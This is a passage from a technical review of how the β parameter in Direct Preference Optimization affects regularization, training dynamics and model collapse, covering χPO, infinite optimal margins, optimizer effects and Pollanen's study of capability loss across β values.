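$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Suppose training raises a one-in-a-million answer to 50%. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 125,000. When rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal model under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$. With the χ² term, the limit is roughly $1+R/\beta$. At β = 0.05 and $R$ = 1, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

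The resulting method, χPO, needs only a small change to DPO. Where the DPO loss uses $\log z$, with $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and caps the resulting difference between the two answers. The new $z$ comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm has to stay because the χ² penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the step that expresses the reward in terms of the model.

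In the two-answer illustration with a one-in-a-million flaw, this change lowers the threshold from β = 0.072 to about 0.000002. The switch also becomes more gradual. The flawed answer's share rises from 10% to 90% over a ninefold range of β, compared with a 1.4-fold range under KL alone. Common answers are much less affected. An answer with a 10% probability and a reward lead of 1 overtakes its 90% rival at β = 0.15, compared with 0.46 under KL. In the three-answer example, the β values of the two takeovers now differ by a factor of about 18,000, up from four. However, χ², like KL, does not depend on an answer's quality, so it also holds back good answers that are extremely rare.

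To test χPO, Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a model with 1 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to baseline summaries, averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
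| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

χPO survived a β at which DPO failed almost completely. It barely improved on DPO's best result, though, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the noise. Part of the contrast at β = 0.005 also comes from comparing the methods at the same β, because that β restrains the model much more under χPO. The results therefore support a wider safe range better than they support a higher peak.

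Later work qualifies the case against KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that a KL penalty can work well with data that cover only the best model's answers, provided the learner is pessimistic. A pessimistic learner lowers each estimated reward more when less data supports it. χ²-type penalties don't need this correction. These results don't conflict with those of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, who measure success by true reward alone, while Zhao and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward.

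Without pessimism, the known guarantees for KL are worse. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), they require either data on everything the learner might choose to do or a number of examples that can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. Halving β squares such an exponential factor. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) has since adopted the same mix of χ² and KL.

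### When consistent preferences make the reward infinite

DPO has another weakness, which doesn't depend on a wrong estimate for unseen answers. If nine out of ten people choose the better of two answers, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite preference margin, where the implied preference is also 90%. But most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the better answer has won 100% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite reward gap. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ therefore keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, and no finite margin minimizes it.

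*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal margin is infinite for every β above zero if no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability separately. β can slow the model's progress towards that optimum but can't change it. In this sense β stops regularizing, and only a limit on training keeps the margin finite.

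The optimum also barely constrains what the model writes. The loss reaches its lowest value once the worse answers have zero probability and the better ones have any probability above zero, so almost all the probability can go to text that never appeared in the data.

Fisch and colleagues show where the probability might go, using a toy model that ignores word order and has one adjustable weight per word. Suppose the better answer is "Keep the loaf in a paper bag" and the worse one is "Keep the loaf in a plastic bag". Training raises the weight of "paper", lowers that of "plastic" and leaves the other words alone. The model ends up favouring "paper paper paper paper paper paper paper", and the better answer's probability falls towards zero. Real language models take context into account, so this is only a possible explanation of how a preference for good text could lead to degeneration. The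 effect is strongest when the two answers are nearly identical.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a formula that connects this problem to the threshold. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of better and worse answers in the data, the optimal DPO model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The implied reward is thus the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's wins to its losses. If an answer wins three times as often as it loses, its weight is multiplied by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, at β = 0.1, and by $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, at β = 0.05. The ratio is infinite at any β for an answer that never loses, and undefined for an answer that is missing from the data.

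The optimal reward becomes infinite because there are too few judgements, and human preferences need not be so extreme. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that if every answer has some chance of losing and the number of possible answers is finite, the optimal reward is finite. β then works as the two-answer formula describes. Collecting several judgements per pair would bring real datasets closer to this case.

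Fisch and colleagues propose two other remedies. One adds a penalty on the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained model, which becomes very large if the trained model abandons answers that the reference would give. In a simplified case with one preference pair, this makes the optimal margin finite:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\alpha-1)$$

Here α is β divided by the weight of the added penalty, and must exceed 1. At β = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.001, the margin settles at 46 nats. The other remedy, distillation, trains a separate reward model and then trains the language model to match the reward model's finite reward gaps.

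On ordinary preference data, distillation did only slightly better than DPO. In a comparison by Fisch and colleagues on helpfulness prompts, a judge model preferred distillation's answers to those of the SFT starting point 65.6% of the time, and DPO's 64.2% of the time. An infinite optimum evidently does little harm if training stops far short of it.

### From the optimum to a real training run

The threshold formula describes a model that has fully optimized its objective, but real runs can end elsewhere. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides direct evidence of this from reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current model and continues training. If each round reached its optimum, $k$ rounds would multiply the original reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ a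 total of $k$ times, producing the same model as one round at $\beta/k$. In the experiments, the two approaches produced similar proxy rewards, but true reward was significantly higher with resets.

One reason is training time. In the equations of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the KL term pulls the log-odds of bad answers back towards their reference value at a speed proportional to β. When β is small, this pull is weak, and a short run can end long before the pull balances the reward.

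A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest approximation it can to the true reward, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. Two datasets that express the same preferences in different proportions can therefore produce different models, and presumably different collapse thresholds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that, at small β, a model with this limitation drifts towards a few high-scoring outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives loss of variety from the optimal solution itself, so it can occur even without this limitation.

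Even if training reached the optimum, a developer could not calculate the threshold in advance. It is easy to compute how rare a given text is under the reference model, but the reward gap is much harder to find because it requires knowing the true quality of answers that the reward model gets wrong. The first flaw to dominate the model's output is the one with the largest $G/\log N$ among all possible answers, and people may never have seen it before the model starts producing it.

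Each prompt also has its own threshold. If the thresholds vary widely, the average score falls gradually as β is lowered, even though each prompt switches abruptly. A sharp drop in the average, like Tulu-2's, would require many prompts to have similar thresholds, perhaps because they share a flaw. The two-answer formula can't confirm this explanation, because some choice of $G$ and $N$ will reproduce almost any threshold.

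## Does β control how far the model moves?

β only partly controls how far the model moves. With the rest of the training recipe fixed, a smaller β usually lets the model move further from the reference model, but below a certain value, lowering β further reduces the movement. Kruzhilov traces this reversal to the DPO gradient, where β sets both the size of each update and the margin at which updates fade.

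### A weaker push that lasts longer

Training raises the preference margin Δ by following the slope of the loss. For DPO, that slope is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The margin starts at zero, where the sigmoid equals one half, so the first push has size β/2. That is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. As the margin grows, the sigmoid factor shrinks and the push fades. If β is ten times smaller, the margin has to grow ten times as large before the push fades by the same proportion.

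A smaller β therefore gives a weaker push that lasts longer. The model moves further only if training continues long enough for the push's longer duration to make up for its lower strength.

To find where training ends, Kruzhilov assumes that it stalls once the slope falls below some small size τ. This one number stands in for noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

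$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the slope is smaller than τ from the first step, and the model doesn't move. Above 2τ, the final margin rises steeply with β and peaks at about 0.28/τ nats, near β = 4.6τ. Beyond the peak, increasing β lowers the margin and keeps the model closer to the reference, which matches the usual account of β.

When τ = 0.0006, the formula gives a margin of $\log(165.7)/0.1$, or 51 nats, at β = 0.1 and 275 nats at β = 0.01. As β decreases further, the margin peaks at about 464 nats near β = 0.0028, then drops to 270 nats at β = 0.0015. The model does not move at any β below 0.0012.

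### The Qwen3-4B sweep

Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with HelpSteer3, a set of about 36,000 human-labelled preference pairs. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. Each run made six passes through the data with plain gradient descent and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The first measured gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

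The final KL divergence was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The table shows most of a finer sweep, next to the formula's margins for τ = 0.0006.

| β | Margin from the formula (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
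| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula gets the shape of the curve right, but the margins it predicts are three to four times too large over most of the range. The match in shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep.

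At the low end the formula fails. It predicts no movement at β = 0.001, yet the KL divergence there was higher than at β = 0.02. A simpler calculation does better. While βΔ is small, the sigmoid stays close to one half and the margin grows at a steady rate, which gives

$$\Delta\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,g^2H$$

Here $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and $g$ measures how strongly the average margin responds to changes in the weights. With Kruzhilov's values for this sweep, $g$ ≈ 250 and $H$ ≈ 0.91, the predicted margins are 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001. The measured margins were 16 and 28. These runs were progressing slowly but had not stalled, so more steps or a higher learning rate would probably have moved the models further.

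β controlled distance fairly well in the middle of the range. For β from 0.005 to 0.075, β times the KL divergence stayed between 0.0042 and 0.0058, so halving β roughly doubled the KL divergence.

### Why the optimizer matters

Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so halving β halves the first update. Most language-model training instead uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Halving β halves both, so their ratio stays the same.

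The cancellation is not quite complete, because Adam adds a small constant $c$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are the average and typical size of the gradient with β factored out, and η is the learning rate, the update is

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+c/\beta}$$

The constant matters only when β is tiny. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that it halves the first updates at β ≈ 0.00000065 but shrinks them by less than 0.01% at β = 0.01. AdamW runs on the same data fit this estimate. The model stayed close to the reference for all six passes when β was 0.000001 or lower, but clearly learned when β was 0.001.

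This weakens one objection to β sweeps at a fixed learning rate, such as the one Dutulescu and colleagues ran on OLMo-3. Under Adam, lowering β within the usual range barely changes the size of the first updates, so such a sweep mostly varies how long training keeps pushing the model.

### Why small β still destroys models

Under Adam, lowering β does not weaken the updates enough to prevent collapse at the values where DPO models have broken down. Tulu-2 became degenerate at β = 0.005, thousands of times higher than the value at which Kruzhilov's AdamW updates shrank by half.

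Under plain gradient descent, the protection depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's stopping model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves the β at which the margin peaks and doubles the margin at that peak. The same β can therefore be above the value where the margin peaks in one training recipe and below it in another.

The number of steps also matters. Liu and colleagues trained in batches of 32 for up to three passes, or about 6,000 updates. A run at the same β that stops after a few hundred updates may end while the model's answers are still improving.

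A model that survives a very small β may be robust or may have barely trained. The measured KL divergence shows which. At β = 0.0005, Qwen3-4B had moved only 0.04 nats per token, so its survival there would be little evidence about its collapse threshold.

Kruzhilov also compared pairs of runs in which the learning rate rose by the same factor as β fell. With plain gradient descent, this keeps the first updates the same size. In all four comparisons, the run with the smaller β moved roughly 3 to 10 times as far as the other.

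| Model and data | Larger β (learning rate) | KL per token | Smaller β (learning rate) | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 0.02 (0.0005) | 0.28 | 0.01 (0.001) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.1 (0.0001) | 0.008 | 0.05 (0.0002) | 0.085 |
| Ministral-3B, UltraFeedback | 0.03 (0.0001) | 0.12 | 0.01 (0.0003) | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.015 (0.001) | 1.3 | 0.005 (0.003) | 4.1 |

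For the first pair, Kruzhilov also measured quality on AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge. The run at β = 0.02 scored 62.4%, and the run at β = 0.01, which used twice the learning rate, scored 48.6%. Their loss curves nearly coincided, but loss values aren't comparable across β, so similar curves don't imply similar quality.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant. The best possible model stays the same, but β no longer scales the gradient, and the margin at which training stalls becomes

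$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

This margin always grows as β falls. When Kruzhilov adjusted the learning rate to keep the updates equal, models trained with the new loss scored within about 1 point of those trained with ordinary DPO at both settings. The new loss makes β easier to interpret but does not produce better models.

### Trading β against the learning rate

At a given β, the learning rate can determine whether a model collapses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) show this in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, where they trained a small model on a stronger model's correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, a method they call reinforcement distillation. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct solutions, then trained it on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions in a single pass of 1,661 AdamW steps. The table gives each run's peak accuracy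 on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy (%) | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 78.3 | stable |
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 80.3 | stable |
| DPO | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 80.9 | collapsed after the peak |
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.0000002 | 81.2 | peaked at step 1,600 |
| DPO | 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 82.3 | peaked at step 1,000 |

In the first three runs, Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate as they lowered β, aiming to keep the first updates similar in size. They conclude that a larger β makes training more stable but limits the peak. However, the runs used AdamW, and if β cancels as Kruzhilov describes, the first updates at β = 0.001 were about 100 times larger than at β = 0.1. The collapse could then be due to the high learning rate, the small β or both.

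The last two rows are a fairer comparison because Xu and colleagues tried four learning rates at each β. A learning rate of 0.0000002 gave the highest peak at both. We would expect this if AdamW cancels β, since otherwise the best learning rates should have differed by about a factor of ten. The smaller β peaked 1.1 points higher, but some of that lead may be luck, because each peak is the best of many checkpoints. In a separate evaluation with 16 answers per problem, the best checkpoint at β = 0.001 scored 81.3%.

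At β = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.000001 led to collapse, while a fifth of that rate produced the best DPO result. A β of 0.001 is therefore not in itself too small for this model and data.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SimPO. A run with β = 2 peaked slightly higher than one with β = 10 but collapsed sooner. The run with β = 10 also used a lower learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so its extra stability may not come from β.

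They then removed β altogether. As β approaches zero and the learning rate rises to compensate, the SimPO loss behaves like

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Without a sigmoid, the push on the margin does not weaken as the margin grows. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model peaked at about 80.8% on MATH-500 and then collapsed. At 0.0000002, its best checkpoint scored 81.7%, slightly above tuned DPO. A low learning rate and a short run can therefore restrain the model in place of β, at least long enough to reach a good checkpoint.

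The model also stopped collapsing at the higher learning rate when Xu and colleagues reduced the weight on the worse answer by multiplying the second term by 0.8. Its average over five benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 47.2% for the best DPO run. Like the uniform weights in the OLMo-3 experiments, the change made training more stable without raising β.

### Changing β during training

A fixed β treats every preference pair alike, and several methods adjust it during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which sets β separately for each pair. The method estimates the model that training with a slightly smaller or larger β would have produced. It does this by slightly enlarging the difference between the trained and reference models' raw token scores for a smaller β, or slightly shrinking it for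 a larger one.

ε-DPO lowers β for a pair of answers if its estimates suggest that a smaller β would separate the better answer from the worse one more clearly, and raises β if they suggest that a larger one would. If the estimates show no consistent trend, it leaves β unchanged. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. The estimates need no extra runs of either model, because DPO already computes the scores from both.

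With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO scored 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with a published 40.3% for DPO. The reported score for β-DPO, an earlier method that sets one β for each batch, was 43.4%.

The two adaptive methods tend to adjust β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises β when margins are large, to hold the model back. Lee and colleagues found that their rule raises β mostly for pairs with small margins. They point out that this scales up the gradient, so the model learns more from confusing examples. Their method therefore relies partly on β to make updates larger. Adam doesn't remove this effect, because it cancels a factor that all pairs share but not differences between pairs in the same batch.

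In a separate test with Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used starting β values between 0.01 and 0.5. ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO, and at similar KL divergence it did better than a method that periodically updates the reference model. They did not test whether adapting β prevents collapse at much smaller starting values.

### What to report with a collapse threshold

A collapse threshold stated only as a value of β doesn't transfer from one training recipe to another. Changing the loss can reverse the effect of β on the updates. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, starts with a gradient proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes its first updates larger. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives that, for a loss like SimPO's, β changes both the size of the gradient and how much each training pair counts. Developers also search different ranges of β for different losses. *Normalized Rewards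 for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO.

Anyone reporting a threshold should therefore give the loss, reference model, optimizer, peak learning rate and schedule, batch size and number of steps, and say whether training updated all the weights or only an adapter such as LoRA. Kruzhilov used LoRA throughout, on models with at most about 4 billion parameters, so the β values from those sweeps may not carry over to full fine-tuning of larger models.

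The most useful addition is how far the model actually moved, measured as both KL divergence per token and the mean preference margin on held-out pairs. Three of Kruzhilov's settings for Qwen3-4B show why these measurements are useful.

| Data | β | Learning rate | KL per token (nats) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.28 | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.54 | 54.7 |
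| UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 48.6 |

The last two settings have the same β, but the model that moved further scored 6 points worse. The training data also differ, so these results can't establish a KL divergence threshold for collapse.

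## Do all abilities fail at once, and can the damage be undone?

Near the collapse threshold, a model can lose one ability while still improving at another, even if all its abilities fail beyond that threshold. For example, the OLMo-3 control version with random weights got worse at coding but better at mathematics, whereas standard DPO at the same β ruined both.

Whether a damaged model can recover is much less clear. Marco Pollanen studied both questions in *The Viscosity of Logic*, using a finer sweep than most. The study found abrupt changes and apparently lasting damage, but used very few test questions and interpreted β in the opposite direction from usual.

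### Fourteen questions at thirteen values of β

Pollanen trained three base models (models with no preference training): Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each DPO run used LoRA on a fresh copy of a base model and lasted 200 AdamW steps, with four preference pairs per step. The 13 values of β ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1 and were closest together between 0.006 and 0.015.

The main tests did not ask the models to write anything. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to a right and a wrong answer. There were three questions on logic, three on arithmetic, four on format (such as producing JSON, a structured data format), two on sycophancy (resisting a false claim) and two on negation. The score is the right answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's, so a positive score means that the model favours the right answer. These are Mistral's scores, each from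 a single run:

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Sycophancy | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 1.09 | 4.25 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | −1.81 | 3.59 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | −0.13 | 1.56 | 5.12 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 2.68 | −0.52 | 0.82 | 3.88 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | −1.11 | −0.70 | 3.75 |
| 0.008 | **0.16** | 2.67 | −1.11 | 1.29 | 3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 1.55 | 3.83 |
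| 0.010 | **0.04** | 2.75 | −0.90 | 1.25 | 3.66 |
| 0.012 | **0.15** | 2.72 | −1.09 | 0.87 | 3.67 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 2.68 | −1.14 | 1.30 | 3.48 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 0.39 | 3.17 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 2.65 | −1.24 | 0.40 | 2.47 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | −0.09 | 2.02 |

Logic was positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, and within that band it was negative at 0.009. Arithmetic barely changed over a 200-fold range of β.

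The other two models behaved differently. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative throughout, although its format and sycophancy scores changed. To check whether LLaMA-2 had simply trained too slowly, Pollanen varied the learning rate 20-fold at three values of β, and the logic score was negative in all nine runs. Qwen's scores changed gradually. At β = 0.01, the logic scores were 0.04 for Mistral, −0.95 for LLaMA-2 and 1.08 for Qwen.

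*CapTrack* (2026), a larger study, measured what seven models of up to 80 billion parameters forgot during fine-tuning on legal and medical data. The pattern of forgetting again differed systematically between model families, but it did not depend consistently on size. A threshold found in Mistral may therefore be a poor guide to a LLaMA or Qwen model of the same size.

### Is Mistral's logic band real?

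The band depends on how the average combines three questions. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored −0.62 and 2.38 on two syllogism questions and −1.62 on an ordering question. Pollanen reports that the second syllogism's score was positive at every β, the first's only at β = 0.001, and the ordering question's never. So no answer changes from wrong to right inside the band. Mistral favours one right answer out of three at every β except 0.001, where it favours two but has its lowest average logic score.

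One question also dominates the format score. At β = 0.01 it scored −4.48, while the other three averaged 0.29.

Another problem is that the positive scores in the band could be due to chance. Over five random seeds at β = 0.006, Mistral's logic score had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of 0.13. The positive scores are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.16, so none is much more than one standard deviation above zero. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can flip between seeds in this region. LLaMA-2's variance at the same β was 27 times smaller.

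In a separate experiment, five runs with different seeds at β = 0.01 averaged 0.29 on logic, which makes a positive logic score at that setting more credible. But the same five runs averaged −0.75 on sycophancy, while the single run in the table scored 1.25, so using one run per setting can give a score with the wrong sign.

Pollanen also measured training roughness, the average change in the preference margin from one step to the next:

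$$R=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|m_t-m_{t-1}|$$

Here $m_t$ is the margin at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Roughness was 37% lower at β = 0.009 than at β = 0.008, the largest change between neighbouring values and equivalent to a 59% rise when lowering β. Pollanen suggests using roughness to find sensitive values of β, which tests with several seeds could then confirm. This would be convenient because training already produces the numbers needed to calculate it.

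However, the final margin also fell by 32% at the same point. Larger margins allow larger changes between steps, so the two drops may have the same cause. Other signs of a boundary appear at different values of β. The variance between seeds peaked at β = 0.006, and in a shorter experiment with different logic questions, Mistral's score rose by 175% between 0.009 and 0.010. These results suggest a sensitive range of β, but they don't establish a sharp boundary.

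### Which way does β run?

In the usual reading of DPO, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference, whereas Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure to change the model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that explains the usual reading. DPO can reach its optimum and still favour the worse answer if the reference model's log-probability for that answer exceeds its log-probability for the better one by at least the reward gap divided by β. A smaller β raises this threshold, so training can overturn stronger preferences in the reference model.

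Chai's *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* also reverses the usual reading, attributing weak learning to a low β and excessive drift to a high one. This can happen when β scales the updates, but AdamW, which Pollanen used, mostly cancels that effect. Pollanen returns to the usual direction when proposing an explanation for the band, suggesting that the KL effect is weak below it and may constrain updates above it.

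Part of the confusion may come from the margin. Pollanen calls it "the optimized proxy" but gives no formula. DPO's implied reward includes β, as in Oakland University's *DPO Demo*, so a margin between two such rewards is βΔ, not Δ. The published numbers fit this definition. Under AdamW, Δ should grow at least as large at a small β as at a large one, yet Mistral's reported margin was much smaller at the lowest β. Dividing by β restores the usual direction:

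| β | Reported margin | Margin divided by β (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.002 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.020 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | 8.3 | 83 |

If the reported margin is βΔ, Mistral's preference margin was about 34 times as large at β = 0.0005 as at β = 0.1. A margin of thousands of nats is extreme, so it is surprising that the model still scored well on arithmetic. But the tests only required it to rank fixed answers, so they could have missed problems in the text it generates.

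One result hints that the abilities did fail together. Mistral scored zero on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K at β = 0.002. Pollanen treated the zero as missing data. Mistral may really have degenerated, since OLMo-3 collapsed at the same β, or the evaluation may have been faulty. The paper mentions no zero at the two smaller values of β, which makes a fault more plausible.

The meaning of the format scores also depends on whether a low β weakens or strengthens regularization. Pollanen describes Mistral as starting with good formatting, at 4.44, and losing it as β rises. In the usual reading, a low β weakens regularization, so the model is freest to leave its starting point at β = 0.0005. Format settles between −0.9 and −1.24 from β = 0.006 upwards, so the untrained model may have scored about −1.2 and reached the high score through training. The table of results doesn't include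 the untrained model's score, which would settle the question.

As β falls from 0.1, Mistral's logic score follows a familiar pattern, improving until about 0.01 and then getting worse. A fine-tuned Mistral did best on AlpacaEval 2 at the same β. GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02, which Pollanen presents as a benchmark gain hiding a strongly negative logic score. But that score was only −0.02, so there is little conflict between the two measures.

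### A large margin and poor logic

For LLaMA-2, Pollanen found a correlation of −0.91 between the preference margin and the logic score across the 13 runs. Pollanen concluded that a developer who picks the run with the largest margin may pick a model with impaired reasoning.

If the margin includes β, this correlation is hard to interpret. Mistral's published scores show how much the definition matters. Recalculating its correlations with the margin divided by β reverses all three:

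| Mistral's ability | Correlation with reported margin | Correlation with margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.27 | −0.61 |
| Format | −0.70 | 0.65 |
| Negation | −0.64 | 0.58 |

LLaMA-2's correlation might also reverse. The LLaMA-2 models that moved least would then have the worst logic scores, and the result would no longer be evidence that training too hard had damaged logic.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. LLaMA-2's logic score could fall only slightly and still give a correlation of −0.91 if it fell steadily as the margin rose. Pollanen calls this score "frozen", whereas *Capability Traps in DPO*, apparently a later version of the study, describes a sharp fall in one model's logic.

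The practical advice still holds, because a margin that includes β is a poor basis for comparing runs with different β, whatever its relation to logic. The DPO loss has the same problem, which Kruzhilov avoids by setting β to 1 when calculating every run's held-out loss.

### Does the damage last?

To test whether training history matters, Pollanen ran two groups of Mistral training runs that ended at the same β, with five seeds in each group. One group used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200.

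| Average score | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen interprets this as hysteresis, meaning the final state depends on the path taken to reach it, and warns against starting with a high β and lowering it during training.

The difference in logic is probably not just chance, since logic got worse with all five seeds. A rank test, which uses only the order of the differences, gave p = 0.0625. That is the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, so the rank test could not have reached the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the paper compares three abilities, and a standard correction for this would lower the cutoff to 0.017, which none of the t-tests meets.

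The more serious problem is that the second path had twice as much training. Pollanen treats the extra steps as a reason to expect better results, but longer training can do harm by itself, as it did when Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral for ten passes at a constant β. Without runs that spend all 400 steps at β = 0.01, we can't separate the effect of the path from the effect of more training.

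It is also unclear whether the damage arose at β = 0.02. In the single-run sweep, Mistral's logic score after 200 steps at that value was −0.02, slightly better than the −0.12 at the end of the longer path. Scores measured at the switch would show which stage caused the damage. *Capability Traps in DPO* finds the lasting damage in maths and formatting, which supports the format result but leaves the logic result in doubt.

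Even a confirmed path effect would not show whether a collapsed model can recover, because neither path used a β small enough to cause an obvious collapse, and β = 0.02 is usually read as the more restrained setting. A recovery test would run in the opposite direction, training first with a β small enough to cause harm and then with a larger one.

The DPO loss gives little reason to expect that raising β would undo the damage. The loss always pushes the margin up, though more weakly as the margin grows. If training at β = 0.01 has produced a margin of 500 nats, raising β to 0.02 makes this push about 70 times weaker, so the model would mostly stop changing rather than return to the reference. An explicit KL penalty does pull the model back toward the reference, but this doesn't guarantee that lost abilities return.

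In *CapTrack*, fine-tuning on example answers caused the most forgetting, and preference training could partly restore what a model had lost. This finding doesn't show how to repair a model that preference training itself has broken.

### What a decisive replication would need

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the path test by early December 2026. What appears to be a later version of the study was eligible for Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge in which participants used coding agents to check conference papers claim by claim. The challenge ended on August 2, apparently without a published check of this paper.

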